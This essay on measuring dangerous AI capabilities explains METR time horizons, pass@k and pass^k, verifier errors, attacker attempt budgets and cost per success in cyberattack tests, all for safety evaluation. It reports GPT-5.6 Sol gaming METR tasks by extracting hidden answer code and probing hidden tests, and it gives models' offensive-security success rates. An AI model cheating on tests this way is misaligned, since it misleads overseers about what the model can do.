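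Better attacks are a more efficient source of evidence than more prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks would succeed against a risky model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. But if the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third.

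Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the first, testers would have to try the campaign on a model they know has the capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often the attacks succeed. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers.

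### The same model at 50% and at 80%

METR's time horizons build a required success rate into the measure of capability itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and compared their times with AI models' success rates. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. METR usually makes six runs on each task and fits the curve

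ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *t* is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 3 hours. If a red line prohibited models that can do eight hours of skilled software work, Mythos Preview would cross it at a required success rate of 50% but fall well short at 80%. The 16-hour figure is uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

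Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. On METR's curve, multiplying the odds of success by a given factor always requires dividing the task length by a fixed factor. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 and, for Mythos Preview, divides the length by about 5. Going from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, which would divide the length by about 250, to less than four minutes.

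That last figure is not a measurement. METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the estimates would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, so the curve is least trustworthy around four minutes.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks, but its rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the first group, both an existence claim and a claim of very high reliability would be true, even though the average across all the tasks is near 50%.

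### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

Success rates also depend on how testers treat runs in which the model cheats. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

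METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest for the same model. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR regards none of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

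How to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the capability being claimed. If a threshold concerns software engineering, counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. If the threshold concerns breaking into computer systems, the cheating may itself be evidence of the capability. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the measured success rate can also depend on that wording.

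### How well horizons measure real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can check the result. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart therefore greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's figures support such a gap, since agents completed just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. But those figures come from different models and a different mix of work, so they are not a direct check on METR's 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview.

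Test conditions limit other comparisons too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of a newer OpenAI model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. The tasks also differ from METR's, so nobody can tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from the lack of written reasoning.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models did better at coding than at work that requires judgement, so a single success rate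 across both would hide the difference.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new suite and new testing software, and the results shifted, though mostly within the earlier margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A threshold of eight hours depends on the level, and an error of that size could turn a measured horizon of 5 hours into 11.5.

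## How pass@k, best-of-n and pass^k relate to the two claims

The laboratory's 30% success rate is the chance that a single run succeeds. The chance of success is higher for someone who can try again after a failure, and lower for someone who needs the model to succeed every time. Pass@k and pass^k convert the single-run rate into the first and second of these chances, respectively.

### At least one success, or success every time

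Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance that *k* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The chance that all *k* runs succeed is

pass^k = *p*^*k*.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if any of the model's *k* answers passed. A programmer with such tests can throw away the answers that fail, so one passing answer is enough.

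Three years later, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", in *τ-bench*. Their benchmark simulates a shop and an airline, where an agent changes orders or bookings for a simulated customer. In their view, pass@k measures whether an agent can find a solution, whereas customer service needs reliability and consistency. An airline, for example, can't rebook the same passenger eight times and keep the best result.

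El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, likewise call pass@k a measure of capability and pass^k a measure of reliability. In their example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. A single correct output is enough to prove an existence claim, although their statement that it "proves nothing" is fair for a product that has to work every day.

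The two measures move apart quickly as *k* grows:

| Success rate (*k* = 1) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 30% | 97% | practically 100% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| 90% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 35% | 0.003% |

At *k* = 1, both measures equal *p*, so they express the rate claim. At *k* = 100, pass@k is practically the same for a model that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time. With unlimited attempts, it would be 100% for every model with a success rate above zero, so it would express only the weakest existence claim, that success is possible. The random program UNIFORM also satisfies that claim. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeated sampling is only practical if it works within a feasible budget.

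Pass^k is a strict test of consistency. A model with a 90% success rate has about one chance in 38,000 of succeeding in 100 runs out of 100.

For a single task, neither measure contains any information that *p* lacks. A threshold on pass@k or pass^k is therefore a threshold on the success rate. The next table gives the lowest success rate that satisfies each rule:

| Rule | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
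|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k of at least 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.69% | 0.069% |
| pass^k of at least 50% | 50% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 99.93% |

Whoever picks *k* therefore needs a reason for the choice, such as the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

### Estimating both measures from ten runs

Chen and colleagues point out that the obvious estimate of pass@k, which puts the observed share of successes, *c*/*n*, into the formula, is biased. For the laboratory's three successes in ten runs, it gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If a model's true success rate is 30%, its true pass@5 is also 83%, but the estimates from many ten-run tests would average only 76%. Pass@5 rises more slowly as the success rate increases, so an unlucky test lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it.

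Their alternative considers every group of *k* runs that could be picked from the *n* runs, and calculates the share of groups with at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The laboratory's ten runs contain 252 groups of five. Only 21 of them consist entirely of failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

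Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k in the same way, as the share of groups in which every run succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Ten runs contain 45 pairs. In three of those pairs both runs succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067.

Substituting 30% into *p*^2 would have given 0.09. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For a model with a true success rate of 30%, the shortcut would give an average of 0.111 over many ten-run tests, while the true value is 0.09. El Filali and Bedar use the shortcut as their definition of pass^k, (*c*/*n*)^*k*, so their version tends to overstate reliability when there are few runs.

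An unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single test. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, the estimate of pass@5 from ten runs has a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

The problem is worst when *k* equals *n*. Ten runs contain only one group of ten, so the estimate of pass@10 is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any *n* and derives the estimate's variance, (1 − *p*)^*n* − (1 − *p*)^(2*n*). If a model's success rate is 6.7%, its true pass@10 is 50%, but about half of all ten-run tests would give an estimate of 100% and the other half 0%.

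A reported pass@10 of 100% may therefore mean only that the model succeeded at least once in ten runs. The laboratory could truthfully report that figure for its three successes in ten runs. Its 95% interval for *p* runs from 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a true pass@10 between about 50% and nearly 100%.

When no attempt succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every *k*. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual standard error estimate is also zero, so a report could print "0%" with no margin of error.

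In fact, failures say surprisingly little about what someone with the same number of attempts could achieve. If *n* runs all fail, then at the upper 95% limit on *p*, pass@n is 95%. A hundred failures are thus compatible with a 95% chance that a user's next hundred attempts include a success. To bring that upper limit down to 10%, testers would need

ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28

failed runs for each attempt the user gets, or about 2,840 failures in a row for a user with 100 attempts.

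Testers can also miscount attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* describes software that treats the automatic tests of a single answer as if they were separate runs. An agent that passes four of ten tests on its only attempt then has a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five has a pass@5 of 1.000, although both failed the task. In a simulation with three agents, the error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct calculation, with eight runs per task, gave scores of 0 to 0.125. The paper presents the mistake as current practice but demonstrates it only on simulated data. Testers could make a similar mistake in a cyberattack test that is divided into steps, by counting a run that completes six of ten steps as six successes instead of one failed attempt at the attack.

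### Two models with the same average

Most tests use a suite of tasks, and a suite average can hide the difference between an existence claim and a rate claim. Suppose a laboratory tests two models on ten servers. Model A takes control of each server in 10% of runs. Model B always takes control of one server and never of the other nine.

| Average over ten tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
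| pass@1 | 10% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 65% | 10% |
| pass@100 | 99.997% | 10% |
| pass^10 | practically 0 | 10% |
| pass^100 | practically 0 | 10% |

The existence claim is true of model A on all ten servers, but of model B on only one. A claim of reliability is true only of model B on that one server. An attacker who can try hundreds of times would prefer A, but one who gets a single attempt at that server would prefer B. The 10% success rate that both models share is not enough to choose between them.

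The order of calculation also matters. Milletarì and Kundu recommend calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging. Pooling all of model B's runs instead would give a success rate of 10% and, from the formula, a pass@100 of 99.997%. The true average pass@100 is 10%, because B never breaks into nine of the servers, however many attempts it makes.

For a given average success rate, differences between tasks always lower the average pass@k and raise the average pass^k. The effect is large in practice. Codex-S, a version of Codex that Chen and colleagues trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each and 77.5% with 100 samples each. If its success rate had been 37.7% on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them, so its rate must have been far lower on many of the problems it failed.

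Yao and colleagues' results show the opposite effect on pass^k. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved a good number of the tasks almost every time.

Testers can see differences like the one between model A and model B only if they repeat each task, because estimating pass@k or pass^k takes at least *k* runs of the same task. Spreading a fixed number of runs over many tasks gives the most precise average, but it leaves fewer runs for each task.

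Training can also change one measure while barely changing the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of the model Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), on 507 business tasks in five areas. The average success rate rose in every area, by between 4 and 14.5 percentage points. Estimates of pass^k also rose, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. If a dangerous capability developed in this way, its success rate would climb while pass@20 hardly changed, so a threshold based on pass@20 would hardly reflect the increase.

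### When someone has to find the successful output

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds, whether or not the user could tell which one did, though in practice the user often has to choose. Best-of-n means producing *n* outputs and keeping the one that a selector ranks highest. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is the result of best-of-k with an oracle selector that already knows the tests.

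Other selectors do much worse. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems when the unit tests chose among 100 samples, but only 44.5% when the selector chose the sample with the highest average token log-probability. That is not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single sample. Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best result from either taking the most common answer or letting another model score the answers rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

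*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking from verification. A ranker compares outputs, while a verifier accepts or rejects each one on its own, so a user with a verifier can keep sampling until it accepts one. If the verifier never makes mistakes, the user's chance of success within *n* attempts equals pass@n. A program that checks formal proofs is nearly that reliable, but most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong output.

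To see what these errors do, let *f* be the chance that the verifier accepts a failed output, and assume that it accepts every correct one. The chance that any given attempt ends in acceptance is

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

and an accepted output is correct with probability *p*/*a*. Further attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they leave *p*/*a* unchanged. The user's chance of ending up with a correct output within *n* attempts is therefore

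(*p*/*a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*],

which can never exceed *p*/*a*. For a model with a success rate of 1%, the results are:

| Failed outputs that the verifier accepts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal to pass@n) | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17% | 17% |

*Chance that the user ends up with a correct output.*

The ceiling is much higher for a model that succeeds often. At a success rate of 30%, a verifier that accepts 1% of failures still lets the user succeed 98% of the time. Verification errors therefore matter most when successes are rare, which is also when an existence claim and a rate claim differ most.

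Wrongly rejecting a correct output matters less than accepting a wrong one. If a verifier rejects half of all correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one, the user needs roughly twice as many attempts but still eventually gets a correct output.

Stroebl and colleagues used Chen and colleagues' Python problems to test the ceiling. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, so many were wrong that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

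The researchers then gave one point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that the verifier accepted. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though computing cost nothing. For a weak model and a high penalty, it could be zero.

The best number of attempts is small but above zero because tasks differ in difficulty, which the formula above doesn't show. If all tasks were alike, a program accepted on the hundredth attempt would be as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first, and a user should either continue indefinitely or never start. In a real suite, easy problems get an accepted program early, so those that remain after many failures are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The numbers come from simple programming problems and models from 2024 or earlier, so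 they don't carry over to dangerous capabilities, but the ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong outputs.

How well pass@k measures danger therefore depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker trying to take control of a server can see whether each attempt worked, so pass@k is close to what the attacker could achieve. A novice with 100 different sets of instructions for producing a pathogen may have no way of telling which set is correct. A high pass@100 then shows that the model can write correct instructions, but the novice's chance of following a correct set may be little better than pass@1.

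### How success grows with the number of attempts

Brown and colleagues measured how far repeated sampling can raise success, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The models are old now, but the size of the effect is still instructive:

| Model | Type of problem | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software repair | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
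| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

*Share of problems with at least one success.*

The best system at the time solved 43% of the software-repair problems with one attempt each. Repeating attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. With the same agent program, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

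The Pythia result is harder to interpret because some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, as with UNIFORM. Pythia-160M is a very small language model, and a mathematics problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts ended in the right final answer. On the programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem. By the rule of three, this puts each model's success rate on any one problem below about 0.03%.

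On a single task, the chance of having failed every time falls exponentially, as (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averages over a suite improve more slowly. Suppose that success rates vary between tasks with a density of 9(1 − *p*)^8, so that low rates are the most common and the average is 10%. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is then

9 / (9 + *k*),

or 47% after ten attempts, 8.3% after 100 and 0.9% after 1,000. Model A also has an average of 10%, but after 100 attempts it leaves only 0.003% unsolved. In the varied suite, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about ten. Such a relationship is called a power law. What happens at large *k* depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, those with success rates close to zero.

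The best settings also depend on *k*. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. Variety helps because only one of the 100 answers has to be right. A model that keeps repeating one answer behaves more like model B. A tester who calculates pass@100 from the success rate at the best single-attempt temperature may therefore underestimate what a user could achieve with 100 attempts at a higher temperature.

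Running every task thousands of times is expensive, so Kazdan and colleagues tried to predict pass@k from far fewer runs. The formula based on groups of runs can't be used when *k* is larger than *n*. Researchers have usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k*, then extended it to larger *k*. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a line are not independent. For one task, *c* and *n* determine the whole curve, just as three successes in ten runs determine the laboratory's curve. A curve may also look straight at small *k* and bend later. In their tests, the extended lines often gave predicted success rates above 100%.

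Their own method repeatedly runs the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. It then fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the success rates across the suite. The fit uses the counts of successes and attempts directly, so tasks can have different numbers of runs. Finally, the method averages 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over the fitted distribution.

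The researchers checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem on three problem sets. With an average of about 1 to 100 runs per problem, their method predicted pass@k more accurately than the older methods for *k* up to 1,000. They could easily separate the benefit of choosing harder tasks from that of the better fit only on artificial data. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a model's safeguards fail at least once, so such forecasts could help developers whose models handle very large numbers of requests.

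The forecasts have limits that matter for dangerous capabilities. The method assumes independent runs with a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover an agent that repairs its code after an error message or an attacker who learns from each refusal. Even with unlimited data, the forecast may be wrong if success rates don't roughly follow a beta distribution. Large developers also need forecasts for values of *k* several orders of magnitude higher than those in the study, which could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

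The method also assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, which is the weakest form of the existence claim. A forecast for a whole suite draws on the tasks that the model has solved. For a single dangerous task that the model has never solved, testers can only use the failed runs to set an upper limit on the success rate, unless better elicitation produces a success.

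## How many attempts an attacker gets and what a failure costs

A model that succeeds in 1% of runs is of little use to an attacker who gets one attempt, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand. The danger therefore depends on the attempt budget, *m*, the number of attempts a realistic actor could make. It also depends on whether the actor can recognise a success and on the consequences of each failure.

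### The smallest dangerous success rate

Suppose regulators want to keep an actor's chance of at least one success below *q*. With *m* independent attempts that chance is pass@m, so a success rate *p* is too high if

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* ≥ *q*.

Moving terms gives (1 − *p*)^*m* ≤ 1 − *q*, and taking the *m*th root of both sides gives the smallest dangerous success rate:

*p*_min = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*m*).

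| Chance of success, *q* | *m* = 1 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 100 | *m* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.69% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.010% | 0.001% |

For large *m*, *p*_min is close to −ln(1 − *q*)/*m*, so an actor with ten times as many attempts needs only about a tenth of the success rate per attempt. The choice of *q* is a judgement about the harm, since an even chance of success might be tolerable for a defaced website but not for a pandemic.

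If the aim is to stop anyone from succeeding, *m* has to include everyone's attempts. If 200 people make 50 attempts each, *m* is 10,000, and *p*_min at *q* = 50% falls to 0.007%. A developer can reduce *m* by closing suspicious accounts, but loses that control if someone steals the model's weights.

Such small rates are hard to rule out. Ruling out a 10% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once takes about 28 failed runs for each attempt in the attacker's budget. Ruling out a 50% chance takes about four per attempt, and a 1% chance takes 298. If the attacker has 1,000 attempts, ruling out a 1% chance would take about 298,000 failures in a row.

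### What a success costs

For an attacker who can retry freely, money is often the main limit on *m*. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A model with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed, so if the average run costs *C*, the expected cost per success is *C*/*p*.

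Irregular gives results for a leading model on two of its own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model succeeded less often on the encryption challenge, but a success there cost much less. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

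An attacker who spends the expected amount may still fail. On the encryption challenge, 41 runs costing about $156 would give an even chance of success, but a 95% chance would take 175 runs and about $670. The same calculation gives *p*_min for a fixed budget. With $1,000, an attacker could afford 262 runs at the encryption challenge or 24 at the network challenge. At *q* = 50%, *p*_min is 0.26% for the encryption challenge and 2.8% for the network challenge, and the model's measured rate on each challenge exceeds that value.

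The measured rates may be imprecise. For example, the 4.16% rate could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

When a model has never solved a task, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, because giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. By the rule of three, the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent on failed attempts. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore suggests a cost per success above about $3,300, while spending $2 rules out only costs below about 67 cents.

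Irregular acknowledges several limits. Skilled attackers may have better tools and pay less per success, while unskilled ones may be unable to reproduce the testers' set-up. Prices fall, so a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Live systems have defences that test systems often lack, which affects both the success rate and the cost. Some attackers care far more about being caught than about cost.

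### Longer attempts or more of them

The cost of a success also depends on when the attacker abandons a run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker who abandoned each run at $10 would have paid about $240 per success instead of $965.

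Stopping a run too early, however, misses late successes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, plots cost per success against the token limit on each run. The cost first falls as longer runs produce more successes, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a success only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

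AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If those were its rates on one target, 50 million tokens would be enough for either 25 short runs, with a 72% chance of at least one success, or one long run with a 30% chance. An attacker who can retry freely would do better with the short runs, but one who gets a single attempt would do better with the long run. Some tasks require long runs, such as a simulated network attack described in AISI's *More compute, more capability* that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

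### When the target can respond

Cost per success is a useful measure for what Irregular calls the wide-net threat model, in which an attacker tries many systems and needs only a few successes. Failed attempts may leave a target unchanged, attribution is difficult, and defenders must pick out real threats from a lot of harmless traffic. In the other threat model, a skilled group, often linked to a state, goes after one specific system. A failure may alert the defenders, close the route the attacker used, or cause a political crisis, so a high chance of success in a few attempts matters more to this group than cost per success.

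A simple model connects the two cases. Suppose defenders detect each failed attempt with probability *d* and shut the attacker out when they do. The attacker otherwise keeps trying. Each attempt ends the campaign with a success, which has probability *p*, or with a detected failure, which has probability (1 − *p*)*d*. The chance that the campaign ends in success is therefore

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

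| Success rate per attempt | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

*Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds.*

An attacker can keep trying if nobody is watching, so any model with a success rate *p* above zero eventually gets in, and the existence claim matters. The rate claim matters if defenders detect every failure, because the attacker's chance of getting in is then *p*.

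An attacker may also lose something with each failure. If a success is worth *V*, a run costs *C* and a failure costs a further *L*, an attempt is worth making when

*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

An attacker who pays $4 per run for a chance at a $100,000 prize profits on average at any success rate above 0.004%, if failures have no other cost. The break-even rate rises to about 9% if each failure costs the attacker another $10,000, and to about 50% if it costs another $100,000.

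Recent tests suggest that models are improving faster at attacking than at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once and averaged a 28% success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved 9 of 10 at least once and averaged 59%. Astra's successful attacks on real software and devices were also substantially cheaper than Sol's at equal token prices. But on tasks that test evasion of security tools, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, and Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evasion scores come from isolated tasks, so they don't estimate *d* for a live network. AISI was similarly cautious about Claude Mythos Preview, concluding from one simulated network that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended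 systems.

### When attempts are slow and success is hard to recognise

In laboratory work, an actor can easily produce written instructions but can try only a few of them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the work still requires materials, practical technique and repeated validation. If each physical attempt took a month, an actor could make 12 in a year, and *p*_min at *q* = 50% would be 5.6%. The rate to compare with that figure is the share of physical attempts that succeed, which may be far below the share of written plans that look correct.

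Two studies that CSIS describes suggest that AI can help much more with writing a laboratory protocol than with doing laboratory work. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed several stages. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and newer models may do better.

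A well-equipped laboratory can make more attempts than a novice and has better ways of recognising success. CSIS reports that expert researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 designs and found 16 that worked. A success rate of about 5% was enough because they could screen hundreds of candidates, but it would be much less useful to a novice who could test only one.

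### A plan with ten steps

Many serious harms require a series of steps that must all succeed. In a hypothetical ten-step plan, a model with a 90% success rate on each step completes the plan in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10), while a model with a 50% success rate per step completes it about once in 1,024 attempts.

Retries can reverse that ranking if the actor can check each step before moving on. With up to five tries per step, the weaker model has a 96.9% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of passing each step and a 73% chance (0.969^10) of passing all ten. It then does better than a model that succeeds 90% of the time but gets only one try per step.

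Checking each step also saves a great deal of work. If each step of the ten-step plan has a 50% chance of success, an actor who can repeat failed steps without limit needs about 20 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish. An actor who finds out only at the end whether the plan worked needs 1,024 complete runs on average, or 10,240 attempts at individual steps.

The success rate per step needed for an even chance of completing the plan falls quickly as the number of checked tries grows:

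| Tries allowed at each step | Success rate needed per try |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.7% |

Retrying only works if the checks are good and the actor can repeat every step. If the checks wrongly pass 10% of failed tries, the weaker model's chance of completing the plan falls from 73% to 32%. If the checks are perfect but one step allows only a single try, the chance falls to 38%.

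A check's error rate also changes from one model to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, and that adding AI judges can worsen results when the judges share blind spots. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

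### When a model fails every time for the same reason

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and use the model's success rate on a single task. A model that lacks a technique the task requires will fail every attempt, so its success rate is zero and the formula correctly gives it no chance of success for any *m*. Using a suite average instead can give the wrong answer. Model B in the earlier example always takes control of one server in ten and never of the others, so its 10% average would wrongly imply that repeated attempts could succeed on the other servers.

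Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured two sources of correlation in a small Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, using five sessions with 256 attempts per problem. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of about 0.40. The remaining correlation between attempts at the same problem was only 0.0007, so those attempts were very nearly independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, for individual mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as independence predicts.

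That evidence concerns fresh answers to a fixed prompt, whereas an attacker in a live network may learn from each failure. If the success rate rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1% on the first to 10% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 9.6% at a constant 1%. But defenders could also learn from the first failed attempt and make a repair that reduces the success rate to zero. Assuming that attempts are independent can therefore understate or overstate the danger.

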